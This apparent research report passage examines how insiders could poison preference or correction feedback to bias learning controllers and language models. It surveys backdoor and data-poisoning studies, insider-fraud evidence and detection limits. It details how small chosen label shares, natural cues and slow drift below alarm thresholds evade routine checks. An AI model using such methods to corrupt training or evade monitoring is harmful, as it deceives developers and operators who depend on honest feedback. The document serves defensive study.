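The best-known figure for chosen labels is 0.5% of the dataset, from *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?* (Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024). Its experiments used DPO on the same Anthropic data as Rando and Tramèr, again with a cue added to the request. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of the answers from 1 to 5. After five passes through the data, 212 chosen examples (0.5%) gave a rating of 3.42. The same number of random examples gave 2.26, and it took a random 4% of the dataset to reach 3.43. On a second measure, which used a reward model trained on honest data, the chosen 0.5% was somewhat less effective than the random 4%, at 2.46 against 3.02.

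This result depends heavily on the attacker being able to add a cue and having a copy of the model trained on honest data, which is used to identify the most influential examples. Those examples differ between models. Llama 2 shared almost none of them with the other two models tested, while Mistral and Gemma shared 22%. Without the cue, Pathmanathan and colleagues had to poison 25% of the data even when they chose the examples, and 50% when they picked them at random.

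An operator on shift has no copy of the model and can't add a secret word to the state of a distillation column. If that operator wanted to make the controller worse at everything, 25% to 50% would be a better guide than 0.5%. But an insider would more likely want to change one kind of decision, and a rare operating state can serve as a natural cue. Wang and colleagues did something similar when they flipped labels only on questions that began with "How". The model then gave longer answers to 70% of those questions and to 54% of the others, so the effect was strongest on the targeted questions but also spread to the rest.

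A simplified version of DPO shows most clearly why a few well-chosen labels can have as much effect as many others. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) analysed a model whose score for each answer is a weighted sum of the answer's features. In this model, flipping a label shifts the training update by a fixed amount in a fixed direction, whatever the model has learned so far. The shifts from different flips add together, so to teach a target policy, the attacker has to find flips whose combined shift cancels the pull of the honest data away from that policy.

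If the honest pull has length G and no flip's arrow is longer than s, the attacker needs at least G/s flips. The number is usually higher because the arrows point in different directions. Ten arrows of length 1 reach a distance of 10 if they all point the same way, but only √10, or about 3.2, if they are at right angles to one another. Yang and colleagues use this to prove that an attack with K flips is impossible when the honest pull is longer than any K arrows from the dataset could reach.

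They also tested their methods on real comparisons taken from Reddit votes, with seven flips among 50 labels and, in a larger test, ten among 401. In the smaller test, both methods found all seven flips, and the retrained policy was about 19 times further from the honest policy than from the target. The researchers had built each target by flipping those labels, so a set of flips that worked was certain to exist. The tests show that an attacker can find a small set of flips when there is one, but they don't show that seven flips in 50 can teach a policy the attacker chooses.

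The arrows also help explain why narrow goals need fewer false labels. False labels about one kind of decision probably push in similar directions, while labels meant to change behaviour everywhere push in many different ones. When Rando and Tramèr limited their attack to requests about murder, a 3% share of false labels was enough to attack the chatbot, instead of 5%, though the effect hardly spread to other harmful topics. *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (2025) describes an attacker who runs the training platform and can pick out every comparison on a chosen topic and reverse some or all of them. In a plant, the equivalent attacker would be an administrator of the feedback channel, who needs no cooperation from the operators.

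### Ratings from ordinary users

In many systems, the person who rates an output can't write it. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) measured how much this protects against manipulation by raters. They trained Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, with KTO, a method that learns from separate thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Of the 2,000 training examples, 10% were poisoned and the rest were ordinary feedback. One of the planted falsehoods was that an invented animal exists.

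With privileged access, the attacker could write the false answer into the training data. The trained model then chose the falsehood in 97% of multiple-choice trials and gave it in 93% of open-ended ones. An ordinary user could choose only the question and the rating, so the model had to produce the false answer itself before the user could reward it. In two versions of this attack, the model chose the falsehood in 51% and 65% of multiple-choice trials, up from 5% before the attack. Each question had two options, so the 51% result is close to chance and suggests that the model no longer rejected the claim but had no clear preference for it.

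In multiple-choice tests, the rate at which the model chose the false answer rose from 34% to 81% for false financial news. For a piece of insecure code, the rate reached 53%, and the model also wrote the insecure version in 60% of open-ended coding tasks. The model mostly did not repeat the other falsehoods in open-ended tests. Even when 2,000 of 5,000 examples were false, it went back to what it had learned before the attack. With 5,000 false examples among 10,000, it gave the false answer 16% of the time.

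Hillel and colleagues suggest that making a model favour something it already does is easier than teaching it a new claim that contradicts what it has already learned. A controller that already varies its steam use is probably closer to the insecure-code case than to the invented-animal case, because the insider would only be rewarding the more wasteful of its usual settings.

### Preferences that a model learns but seldom acts on

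A recent experiment found a similar gap between choosing answers and producing them. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (Wu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) mainly studies poisoned training data that developers adopt because it raises their test scores. When models learned by imitating example answers, and 2% to 10% of the data was poisoned, the planted behaviour appeared in 82% to 100% of tests on new inputs.

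Wu and colleagues then tried DPO, using a training procedure adapted from *PoisonBench* (2024), a standard set of tests for attacks on preference data. Ten per cent of the preference pairs rewarded negative remarks about AI whenever AI came up. On new prompts, such remarks rose from 1% to 30% of answers from Pythia, a model with 2.8 billion parameters, but only to 7% for the larger Qwen2.5-7B. They trained each model only once, so some of the difference between the models could be chance.

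After training on the false labels, both models gave the negative answer a higher probability than its neutral counterpart in about 99% of the poisoned pairs, up from 6.5% for Pythia and 1.3% for Qwen. The answers they wrote still changed little, probably because DPO trains on the comparison between two answers. Suppose the negative answer starts with a probability of 1 in 10,000 and the neutral one with 10 in 10,000. If training moves the negative answer to 2 in 10,000 and the neutral one to 1 in 10,000, the model has learned the preference but will still almost always write something else.

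Hillel and colleagues also repeated their ordinary-user attack with DPO. They call the results comparable to those with KTO, but the effect was only 11% in multiple-choice trials and 5% in open-ended ones. A controller that scores a short list of settings resembles a multiple-choice test, where a learned preference decides the outcome. It may therefore show the preference much more than a controller that generates a setting from a wide range.

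Given the 0.5% result, we can't conclude that DPO is safe. The findings probably differ partly because the experiments made different numbers of passes through the data. Wu and colleagues made one pass. In the experiment by Pathmanathan and colleagues, the chosen 0.5% had almost no effect after two passes, with a harm rating of 2.09 against 1.99 for random examples, and most of its effect came later. A plant that keeps updating the same controller on all its stored labels would train on an old false label many times.

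The shares that worked vary by a factor of a hundred, and they make sense only together with the attacker's access and goal:

| Study | Model and training | What the attacker controls | False share | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | LLaMA 7B, RLHF | Labels anywhere in the dataset | 5%, chosen | Longer answers to 73% of questions |
| Rando and Tramèr | Llama 2 7B and 13B, RLHF | Own requests and labels, with a secret word | 5%, or 3% for one topic | Harmful answers on cue |
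| Baumgärtner and colleagues | FLAN-T5 11B, three rounds of picking the best answer | Added comparisons, including the answers | 1% or 4.6% of comparisons | 18 of 24 attacks succeeded |
| Pathmanathan and colleagues | Three 7B models, DPO | Labels anywhere, a secret word and a copy of the model | 0.5%, chosen | Harmful answers on cue |
| The same, without the secret word | Mistral 7B, DPO | Labels anywhere and a copy of the model | 25%, chosen | Same effect as 50% at random |
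| Hillel and colleagues | Zephyr 7B, KTO | Questions and ratings only | 10% | Falsehood chosen in 51% to 65% of trials |
| Wu and colleagues | Pythia 2.8B and Qwen2.5-7B, DPO | Whole comparisons on one topic | 10% | Planted attitude in 30% and 7% of answers |

### Share of the data or number of labels

A plant may not be able to protect itself by collecting more honest feedback, which helped surprisingly little in experiments by Hillel and colleagues. With 100 false examples about financial news among 10,000 honest ones, roughly 1%, the model still chose the false headline in 73% of trials. They conclude that the number of false examples matters more than the share. They think this is because the false examples all push the same way and honest feedback on other subjects does nothing to oppose them.

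Rando and Tramèr drew the opposite conclusion. Two passes over data with 3% false examples produced a weaker backdoor than one pass over data with 5%, even though they exposed the chatbot to more false examples in total. However, the second pass only repeated the same examples, whereas Hillel and colleagues kept the false examples fixed and added honest ones about other things. Both conclusions can be right because the experiments varied different quantities.

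The effect of false labels probably depends mainly on how many honest labels concern the same decision. This fits the earlier restart example and the theory from Nika and colleagues, in which honest labels work against the attacker's target. Fifty more honest labels from restarts, judged by other operators, would help a lot with restart decisions, while another 10,000 from normal running would do little.

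In a small dataset, it takes fewer false labels to reach a given share. In the penicillin study, a 5% share would be only 107 labels, which one operator could enter in a few shifts.

### What routine tests would show

Tests of general quality missed most of these attacks. Rando and Tramèr's reward models were 74% accurate on ordinary requests when trained with 10% false data and 73% accurate when trained with none. The accuracy of Baumgärtner and colleagues' reward models stayed within 0.2 percentage points of that of models trained without false data. Zephyr scored 63.2% on a general knowledge test before the privileged attack and 62.9% after it. In the DPO experiment, Qwen's helpfulness score rose from 58% to 77%, presumably because 90% of the training pairs were honest and useful.

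Measuring the targeted behaviour directly would have exposed several of these attacks. RankPoison raised the average length of an answer by 36%, which any provider that bills by length would see. Users would notice without statistics that a chatbot praises Coca Cola in nearly every answer. Similarly, the operator of a distillation column can track steam per tonne of product alongside operators' ratings of the controller. Attacks with a cue are harder to catch, because the test has to include the cue. A plant therefore has to test the controller separately in restarts and other rare states.

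Looking for suspicious training examples worked less well. Most of the filters tried by Pathmanathan and colleagues and by Wu and colleagues missed most of the false examples, because the models responded to them much as they did to other examples.

### How far the designs are from a live plant

Every experiment in the table trains on a fixed dataset that already contains the false examples. None raises the share of false examples slowly, keeps each month's change below an alarm threshold, or lets the attacker watch the result and adjust. The three rounds in *Best-of-Venom* are the closest to a live feedback loop, but no person gave new feedback between them.

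It is hard to say whether a live feedback loop would help the attacker or the plant. Rando and Tramèr point out that if they had collected labels repeatedly, people would have marked down the useless text that their chatbots sometimes produced. Honest operators could correct a biased controller in the same way, but only if the change in its behavior were large enough for them to notice.

The simulated attackers also have both more and less information than real ones would. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that theirs can read the whole dataset, which few raters could do. But the simulated attackers have no information about the people around them, while a real operator knows which colleagues work nights and which decisions get little review.

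The models are small, mostly between 3 and 13 billion parameters, and much weaker than current ones. Size alone may not change the result much. Rando and Tramèr found the same 5% threshold at 7 and 13 billion parameters, and *PoisonBench*, which covers 22 models, found that larger models are not always more resistant. The difference between a language model and a controller probably matters more. A language model is trained on a great deal of text before anyone rates it, and this seems to be why it resisted the invented animal. A controller trained on one plant has much less prior knowledge, so false labels might change its behavior more. The controller also has hard limits and alarms, which a chatbot lacks, and its actions change the conditions it faces next.

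The researchers could settle some of this at low cost in the penicillin simulator. Each month for two simulated years, twelve simulated raters could label snippets, one of them with a slight bias towards feeding too much, and the researchers could retrain the controller from its previous version. They could then measure how far the feed rate moves and in which month the honest raters' labels begin to reverse the change.

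## Experiments on learning from operators' corrections

An operator's correction records the situation the controller had reached, what the operator did instead, and when the operator stepped in. Training methods use different parts of this record, so the same false correction can do serious damage in one system and almost none in another.

### From labels to takeovers

The simplest way to learn from a person is to copy recorded demonstrations, which is called behaviour cloning. It works until a small mistake takes the controller to a state the demonstrator never visited. With no example to copy, the controller then makes a bigger mistake. In theory, the total error can grow with the square of the task's length, so doubling the length can quadruple the error.

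In DAgger (dataset aggregation), the learner acts and an expert labels the states it reaches with the actions it should have taken. The software adds these labels to the old ones, retrains the controller and repeats the process. According to *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023), the error then grows only in proportion to the task's length. If an expert skipped some of the states, an auditor could count the missing labels.

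It is difficult to label a machine's actions without controlling it. A driver, for example, judges how far to turn the wheel partly by feeling the car respond. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) therefore lets the human decide when to take over ("HG" stands for human-gated). The human steers the car back to safety and then returns control, and the software records labels only while the human is in control. In the paper's simulation, a car had to weave between parked cars on a two-lane road. Each method started from 10,000 human labels and added up to 2,000 in each of five rounds. HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than DAgger or behaviour cloning, as measured by how often the car left the road or hit something.

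The human now also decides which situations the controller learns from. Kelly and colleagues derived a safety threshold from the takeovers by measuring the controller's uncertainty each time the human stepped in and averaging the last quarter of these values. They used the threshold only to analyse the finished controller, but they suggest that a car could switch to a more cautious controller when uncertainty exceeds it. An operator who habitually stepped in late would probably raise the threshold and so delay that switch too.

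### How much one corrected step counts

Many current methods combine takeovers with reinforcement learning. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes an influential example, HIL-SERL, which trains robot arms. HIL-SERL stores experience in two buffers. One holds every step the robot takes during training, including the takeovers. The other holds initial demonstrations and a second copy of each takeover. Every training batch draws half its steps from each buffer.

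Leaving aside the initial demonstrations for now, the override buffer contains only overrides and supplies half of each training batch. If operators control 5% of the steps, overrides also make up 5% of the other half, or 2.5% of the batch. Overrides therefore account for 52.5% of the training data in total.

In a run of 1,000 steps, the 50 corrected steps account for 52.5% of training, or 1.05% each. The 950 ordinary steps account for the other 47.5%, or 0.05% each, so one corrected step counts 21 times as much as an ordinary one.

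If overrides make up a share p of all steps, the factor is 1 + 1/p. It rises as overrides become rarer, reaching 101 when they make up 1% of steps. A false correction therefore has the most effect when the controller is working well and nobody else is correcting it.

The initial demonstrations lower the factor because they take up room in the override buffer. HIL-SERL usually starts with 20 to 30 of them. Suppose a robot acts ten times a second for an hour, operators control 5% of the steps, and there are 25 demonstrations of ten seconds each. A corrected step then counts about nine times as much as an ordinary one, and overrides make up 23% of training. After ten hours at the same rate, the factor is about 19 if the system keeps all its data.

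People intervene much more early in training. In *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026), humans controlled an average of 54% of steps when training HIL-SERL on five tasks. At that rate, the factor is below three. The 21-times figure better fits a controller that already works and needs only occasional help.

Two more recent systems also store takeovers twice. One is Lin and colleagues' own system, which automates most takeovers and cut the human share to 0.77%. It also copies the automated takeovers into the second buffer, which dilutes the human ones. The other is *Res-HIL* (Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues, 2026), from Siemens and the Technical University of Munich. *SHaRe-RL* (Stranghöner, Hartmann and colleagues, 2025), for industrial assembly, also draws equally from two buffers, but the paper does not specify whether takeovers go into both.

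*Harnessing human expertise for high-precision robotic assembly in industrialized construction* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated window-installing robot from McGill University that stored takeovers only with its other experience. Each training batch combined samples of this experience with samples from 50 fixed demonstrations. In one experiment, the operator intervened for 12 minutes in three hours, or about 7% of the time, so takeovers made up only about 3% of the training data. Under the double-storage rule, the same 12 minutes would make up 53%, ignoring demonstrations. However, the same operator had recorded all 50 demonstrations, so more than half of the training data still came from one person.

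### What corrections add in industrial assembly

Corrections work very well, so plants have good reason to accept their dependence on operators. HIL-SERL reached 100% success on tasks such as inserting memory cards and assembling a shelf, usually after one to two and a half hours of training, while behaviour cloning averaged about 50%.

Stranghöner and colleagues trained a robot to insert industrial connectors with 0.2 to 0.4 mm of clearance. After three hours, it succeeded in every final test if operators had corrected it during training, and in 45% if they had not. The gap is large, although each version had only two training runs and 20 final attempts per evaluation. A version that only imitated people stopped improving at 80% success. The full system took 3.5 seconds, compared with 4.5 for the human expert.

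Res-HIL keeps an existing controller fixed and trains a second network to adjust its actions. If the original controller would move the arm 2 mm to the left and the operator moves it 5 mm, the second network learns to add 3 mm. Iavorskaia and colleagues tested the system on five real tasks, including fitting a peg into a hole and routing a cable. The original controllers, trained on 20 demonstrations, succeeded 28% to 70% of the time. After at most 45 minutes of practice with corrections, success rose to between 88% and 100%.

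### Wrong corrections

A step that appears 21 times as often in training doesn't necessarily change the controller's behavior 21 times as much. HIL-SERL has a separate reward from software that uses camera images to detect whether the task succeeded. If a false correction makes the robot drop a part, replaying that correction should teach the robot to avoid it. HG-DAgger has no such reward and would copy the mistake.

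Res-HIL learns from a task reward and also copies the operator's actions. Within the 30 minutes allowed, it reached 100% success on the easiest task with the copying but only 20% without it, so removing the copying for safety would greatly reduce performance. Because the original controller is fixed, an engineer could at least audit the system more easily by plotting what the second network adds in each situation.

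A reward also can't prevent harmful behavior that it doesn't measure. One Res-HIL task was to fit a lid into an opening, one edge first. HIL-SERL did this properly in 84% of attempts and pushed the lid straight through in the rest, which can damage the parts. A reward that checked only whether the lid was in place would accept both methods, so an operator could teach the damaging one without lowering the success rate.

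Researchers usually assume that bad corrections are honest mistakes. *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* (2025) looks for actions close to the recorded ones that explain the teacher's intent more simply and consistently. That should help with a slip of the joystick, but a steady bias is already simple and consistent, so the method would probably preserve it.

Two older studies seem to disagree about how much bad feedback a learner can tolerate. In *Interactively shaping robot behaviour with unlabeled human instructions* (2019), learners coped with random errors as long as fewer than half of the judgements were wrong. *Improving interactive reinforcement learning* (2019) warns that even a small proportion of bad advice can do considerable harm. The difference may lie in where the errors fall. The first study had plentiful feedback and random errors, so correct judgements could outnumber the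 wrong ones in each state. The second concerned specialised trainers, who give poor advice in states they don't know well.

The experiment closest to modelling a dishonest corrector used right-or-wrong judgements instead of takeovers. In *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills*, Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez (2021) simulated eight trainers for a small Pac-Man game, who were right between 20% and 90% of the time. The software estimated each trainer's reliability by comparing their feedback with what the learner had learned from the game's score.

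With two possible actions, one "right" from a trainer multiplies the odds in favour of that action by C/(1 − C), where C is the probability that the trainer is right. The odds rise fourfold if the trainer is right 80% of the time and fall to a quarter of their previous value if the trainer is right 20% of the time. A trainer who usually lies is therefore as useful as one who is usually right, once the software has estimated each trainer's reliability. The estimates for all eight trainers converged on the true values, and the learner did better than one that assumed every trainer was 80% reliable.

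This method works poorly against someone who lies only occasionally, because the software keeps a single average for each trainer. An operator might be right 90% of the time in normal running but always wrong about restarts, which make up 5% of decisions. The operator's average is 85.5%, which still looks reliable. Because the software applies that average during restarts too, each false judgement would multiply the odds of the wrong action by almost six. Yamagata and colleagues leave to future work the case of trainers who are unreliable only in certain situations.

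### Corrections given only in some situations

An operator can mislead a controller through the timing of takeovers, even if every recorded action is correct. RLIF (reinforcement learning from intervention feedback) gives the step before each takeover a reward of −1 and every other step 0. Its designers give the example of a driver who brakes hard just before a collision, where learning to brake that hard is less useful than learning to stay out of the situation. On average, RLIF performed two to three times better than the best versions of DAgger, and its advantage was larger when the expert was poor.

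The method assumes that people tend to step in when the controller is doing badly. Suppose an operator takes over from a distillation controller whenever it picks an economical setting, then runs the column without error. Every recorded action would pass inspection, but the controller would learn to avoid economical settings. The timing of the takeovers would act as a cost signal, which is what Huang and Zhu's attacker falsified. Luo, Dong and colleagues simulated experts who step in at random and experts who step in when they see a better action, but none who time their interventions to mislead the controller.

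Res-HIL limits this effect. It penalises the three actions before a takeover by 0.05, 0.03 and 0.018, and only for the first two takeovers in each attempt. The reward for success is 10. Iavorskaia and colleagues chose small penalties so that they wouldn't overwhelm the task reward, but this also restricts what an operator can teach through the timing of takeovers alone.

Honest operators also choose when to take over, so selective takeovers are weak evidence of sabotage. Stranghöner and colleagues describe operators deliberately causing rare failures so that the robot can learn to recover. Luo, Xu and colleagues warn against repeatedly giving long interventions that end in success, because the learner then overestimates how well things are going, but an operator who always finishes the task for the robot may only be trying to help.

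### Corrections withheld

Whether a missing correction misleads a controller depends on how the training method treats uncorrected steps. HG-DAgger ignores them, so a withheld correction leaves a gap in the controller's training. RLIF treats them as acceptable. *Interactive Robot Learning from Verbal Correction* (2023) describes IWR, which also trains on the robot's own steps before a takeover but gives them less weight. With IWR, the controller can learn to repeat an error that nobody corrects in time.

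The closest experiment on missing feedback comes from heating control. Liang, Say and colleagues (2025), in *Human-in-the-Loop AI for HVAC Management Enhancing Comfort and Energy Efficiency*, simulated a home where software decides every 15 minutes whether to run the heating or cooling. The home pays market prices for electricity, and the software learns about comfort only when occupants override it. The chance of an override rises with the square of the distance from 22°C. If the controller isn't already correcting the temperature, that chance is about 11% at one degree off, 44% at two and 100% at three.

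The researchers trained the controller with these fully responsive occupants, then tested it with occupants whose chance of responding was capped at levels from 100% down to 50%. The average temperature error changed by up to about 12% when the controller had no information on whether anyone was home, and by less than 0.5% when it could predict this perfectly. Total measured cost fell slightly at the lower caps because fewer complaints counted as less discomfort.

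The result is only partly reassuring. A 50% cap has no effect until the room is about 2.1 degrees off, and the missing complaints were random rather than concentrated in one situation. The controller had also finished learning before any complaints went missing. It earns a small reward for each occupied period without an override, so if it had kept learning, it might have learned from the lack of overrides to save electricity even when the room was uncomfortable.

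*Genie* (2016), a long-running study of software thermostats in offices, found that most users sent only a few feedback messages. It also notes that faults affecting a single office zone often go undiscovered until someone complains. An operator who withheld corrections would therefore look much like other users. During a review period like the one at ENEOS, such an operator could accept poor recommendations without comment.

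One solution is to use instrument readings to determine when the controller needs help. In *Force-Aware Residual DAgger via Trajectory Editing for Precision Insertion with Impedance Control* (2026), the controller requests a human correction when the measured contact force differs from the predicted force. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, describes ThriftyDAgger, which requests help in unfamiliar or risky states. The system can log any requests the operator ignores. The operator could still respond with a bad correction, but could no longer mislead the controller just by doing nothing.

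### An experiment that nobody seems to have run

No published experiment appears to have tested what happens when a person deliberately gives false corrections to a learning controller. The closest security studies alter fixed sets of demonstrations. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026) planted a backdoor in a simulated robot's controller by replacing five of 500 demonstrations. *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies* (2025) considers an attacker who hides a visual cue in the training data, so that a car might accelerate at a red light when the cue appears.

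The McGill window simulator would be a good way to fill this gap, because it already logs every takeover and can't break real windows. Six operators could take turns supervising a working controller, which would be updated after each round. Everyone would be honest in some runs, while in others one operator would secretly try to increase contact force in one rare situation, using wrong corrections, selective takeovers or silence. The researchers would need separate runs for imitation, double storage and single storage, because the controller's behaviour affects which corrections people make next.

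After each update, experimenters could compare the controller's contact force with that of a frozen copy of the original, and record whether the honest operators' corrections reversed the change. Auditors who didn't know which runs were honest would try to identify the saboteur from the logs. Some of the honest crews should include an operator with a good reason to be unusually cautious, such as a recent near miss. Otherwise, the experiment couldn't show how often an audit would accuse the wrong person.

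## What studies of insiders and events among AI raters show

Until someone runs such an experiment, the best evidence on how a dishonest operator might behave comes from insiders who did other kinds of harm. Two of the most detailed studies, one of sabotage and one of fraud, come from the US Secret Service and CERT, a security research group at Carnegie Mellon University. An operator who biased a controller a little at a time might have the same motives as insiders who commit sabotage, but would need to be patient, as those who commit fraud are.

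### Sabotage after a grievance

*Insider Threat Study* (Keeney, Kowalski and colleagues, 2005) examined 49 incidents of computer sabotage in the United States between 1996 and 2002, using court records, investigators' files and interviews. Revenge was at least part of the motive in 84% of them. In 92%, a particular event or series of events prompted the sabotage, most often the loss of the insider's job.

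Most of the insiders had technical jobs, and 59% had already left the organisation when they attacked. Few were subtle, and organisations usually discovered the sabotage because something in a system looked wrong or stopped working. A system administrator at a defence manufacturer planted a hidden program that ran after the company dismissed him. It deleted the only remaining copy of the software the company's production depended on, which cost the company more than $10 million.

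One case came closer to falsified feedback. A software developer who had lost his job used a former colleague's username and password to get into the company's network and deface its website. The first investigation failed to identify him. Six weeks later he got in again, reset every password and changed 4,000 pricing records to false values. False prices, like false labels, could do lasting damage if someone entered them a few at a time. But he changed thousands at once and locked everybody out, so the company was almost certain to notice.

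The study covers "critical infrastructure", but none of its cases came from the energy, water or chemical sectors. Information and telecommunications companies made up 63% of the victims and government bodies 16%.

The insiders' motives in the study apply to a plant better than their methods do. Operators who have left can no longer submit ratings if the plant closes their accounts, so gradual bias is mainly an option for current employees. They may also do harm without obvious sabotage by putting little effort into correcting the controller, and it would be hard to accuse them of anything. One insider in the study, who disliked providing technical support, emailed his employer that he would do a task with "very little effort and no attention to detail". He later resigned and deleted the company's billing system.

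### Fraud that lasted for years

Fraud cases give better evidence of how patient insiders can be. *Insider Threat Study* (Cummings, Lewellen and colleagues, 2012), a later report with the same main title, examined 67 insider frauds, mostly at US financial firms, and 13 frauds by outsiders. On average, in the 47 insider cases whose main events could be dated, the insider had worked for the organisation for more than five years before starting the fraud, and almost 32 months then passed before anyone detected it.

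The typical fraud was shorter than that. The report also gives durations for 61 cases involving insiders or outsiders, which lasted about 25 months on average. The median was six months for frauds involving personal data and 19 months for the rest, so some very long schemes must have pulled the averages up.

Cummings and colleagues split the fraud cases at 32 months. The shorter frauds cost an average of about $382,750 and the longer ones about $479,000. The study's main finding is that "low and slow" offenders did more damage and escaped detection for longer, though the researchers concede that the data show no definitive correlation between duration and loss. The claim about detection is close to circular, because they classed a fraud as slow if it had gone on for a long time before anyone stopped it. The comparison therefore can't show that stealing slowly kept offenders hidden.

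The size of the thefts is more informative. The longer frauds cost only about 25% more in total, so the insiders behind them took much less each month. They averaged 132 thefts each, or 58 without one extreme case of 756. These two averages imply that the researchers knew the number of thefts in only about ten of the longer cases. Dividing the average loss by each gives very roughly $3,600 to $8,300 per theft. The report mentions a manager's approval for transactions above $10,000 as an example of a control that small thefts could evade.

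An alarm on a learning controller could have the same weakness. Suppose a plant compares each month's steam use with the previous month's and investigates any rise of 1% or more. An insider who caused a rise of 0.5% a month would never set off the alarm, but after 32 months the plant would be using 17% more steam.

Few of the offenders needed technical skill. In 57 of the 80 cases, they used authorised access or found a non-technical way around the rules. Submitting a false label is similar, because the insider uses the feedback screen as its designers intended.

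How long an insider's fraud lasted seems to have depended on who checked the work. Fourteen customer service employees took about $18,400 a month and lasted ten months on average, while six accountants took about $11,600 a month and lasted 41 months. Cummings and colleagues suggest that customer service work was easier to audit, and that the accountants were often themselves the main check on the accounts. In one case, an accounting firm rewarded an employee's good work by giving her sole responsibility for two clients' books. She invented an employee at one client and collected the pay for six years, until the client's owner prepared to buy a house and noticed that cash was missing.

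These groups are too small to compare precisely, but the explanation is plausible and applies to feedback. A senior operator who both rates the controller and reviews everyone else's ratings would be in the same position as the accountants.

Among the frauds for which the researchers knew the method of detection, audits uncovered 41%. Customers' complaints, colleagues' suspicions and other non-technical means uncovered 39%, and fraud-monitoring software uncovered 6%. The last figure may understate the software's usefulness because, as the researchers point out, it may have stopped other frauds so early that they never became criminal cases.

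Stolen money is also easier to trace than a false judgement. A bank can compare two records that ought to agree, and a customer whose deposit disappears will complain. Even so, when a temporary employee stole 12 deposit bags in three months, the bank investigated only after the twelfth customer complained. A false preference label leaves no missing deposit for a customer to report, so the figure of 32 months is a poor estimate of how long biased feedback would last.

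Among the 53 insiders in the study for whom the researchers knew whether anyone else was involved, most acted alone, and only four conspired with someone inside the organisation. This is encouraging because a limit on how much of the feedback can come from one person works best against people who act alone. However, the sample would not include a group whose members successfully covered for one another.

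### What samples of offenders cannot show

Both studies contain only insiders whose actions came to light, and all but one of the insider frauds led to a conviction. Cummings and colleagues acknowledge that many organisations don't prosecute, because the case is difficult, the loss is small or the publicity would hurt. *Fixing Insider Threats in the AI Supply Chain*, a 2023 forum post that draws on a RAND review of the research, also warns that companies rarely report insider incidents, so the datasets are probably biased.

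Neither study counts the employees who did nothing wrong, so neither can give a base rate (the number of saboteurs or fraudsters per thousand employees) or show that a warning sign predicts sabotage or fraud. In Keeney and colleagues' study, 80% of the insiders had worried somebody before the sabotage through behaviour such as lateness, arguments or poor work. Whether that helps to identify a saboteur depends on how many honest employees behave the same way.

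Suppose one operator in 1,000 is a saboteur. Suppose also that 80% of saboteurs have worried somebody at work, as Keeney and colleagues found, compared with 20% of honest operators. A plant with 1,000 operators that investigated everyone who had worried somebody would investigate about 200 honest people and have an 80% chance of including the saboteur. Each person investigated would have only about a 1 in 250 chance of being guilty. If 80% of honest operators had also worried somebody, this history would not help the plant identify saboteurs, but Keeney and colleagues would still have found the same 80% among saboteurs.

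Hindsight may also have raised that figure, because someone who has just learned that a colleague wrecked the network is likely to remember arguments that would otherwise have seemed trivial.

The average time to discovery has a related problem, since it leaves out undiscovered frauds. If two frauds are discovered after 12 and 24 months, and a third is still running after ten years, the known cases average 18 months. The insiders who hide best are the most likely to be missing, and they matter most for gradual bias. But companies may deal privately with small frauds they catch early, which would make the known average too long.

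A better design includes people with no bad intentions. Cummings and colleagues describe an experiment by Caputo and colleagues at MITRE, a US research organisation, in which volunteer employees looked for similar information, some acting as malicious insiders and others as honest ones. The two groups approached the task somewhat differently. The experiment proposed for the window simulator would make the same comparison among operators, though volunteers playing a role for a few hours may not behave like someone with a year-long grudge.

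According to Allen, Parsons and colleagues in *Examining Best Practices in Threat Assessment from an Insider Threat Perspective*, recent definitions of insider threat tend to be broader than older ones and may include unintentional acts. Their review cites an analysis of one database in which 44% of insider breaches came from negligence or from people using their employer's resources for their own ends, such as looking up a client's contact details to ask for a date. A company that applied such a broad definition to its feedback channel would count tired and careless raters along with saboteurs, so the total would be a poor measure of deliberate bias.

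### Contractors who rate AI output

The people who supply feedback to AI companies are often contractors, whose position is quite different from a plant operator's. 科技迷M (2026), in *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (roughly, "Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"), describes a former marketing writer, given the pseudonym Katya, who found work through Mercor. The company sells training data to AI developers and says that about 30,000 professionals use its platform each week. An AI interviewed Katya by webcam. To take the job, she had to sign a contract, agree to a background check and install monitoring software.

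Managers never told Katya whose model she was training or what the project was for. They halted the project two days after she started and cancelled it a few days later. A contractor in this position has neither the time nor the information to bias a model gradually towards a chosen goal.

Poor working conditions may cause more false labels than malice does. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* reports a survey of 160 data workers in the United States, whose median pay was $15 an hour. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks, and only 30% were paid for that time. Among workers with a target time for each task, more than half said it was often too short to do the work accurately. Of all respondents, 87% said they regularly received tasks without adequate training. AWU-CWA is a union with an interest in publicising bad conditions,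 and 160 people can't represent the whole industry. Still, workers who must hurry through unfamiliar tasks will make mistakes even if they mean no harm.

The survey also found that 36% believed they were training AI to replace their own jobs. Plant operators might feel the same about a controller that learns from their corrections. Since 85% of the saboteurs in the 2005 study had a grievance, fear of being replaced is a plausible motive, though most people who fear for their jobs presumably still do them properly.

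Some contractors break the rules to save time. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), published by the news site 404 Media in September, reported that several contractors working on OpenAI's models had lost their jobs for using AI to do the work. One contractor said that this was practically the only offence that gets people removed at once, and that reviewers had caught "tons" of people in a group of thousands. Mercor, which employed two of Cox's sources, said that it removes anyone it confirms has used AI to complete a task.

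The reviewers are contractors themselves. Their instructions forbid AI-detection software as unreliable and require them to judge the overall pattern of a contractor's work instead of relying on one clue. They look for repeated words, punctuation typical of AI and tasks finished very quickly. They are not allowed to tell contractors why they suspect AI use, because that would make it easier to hide.

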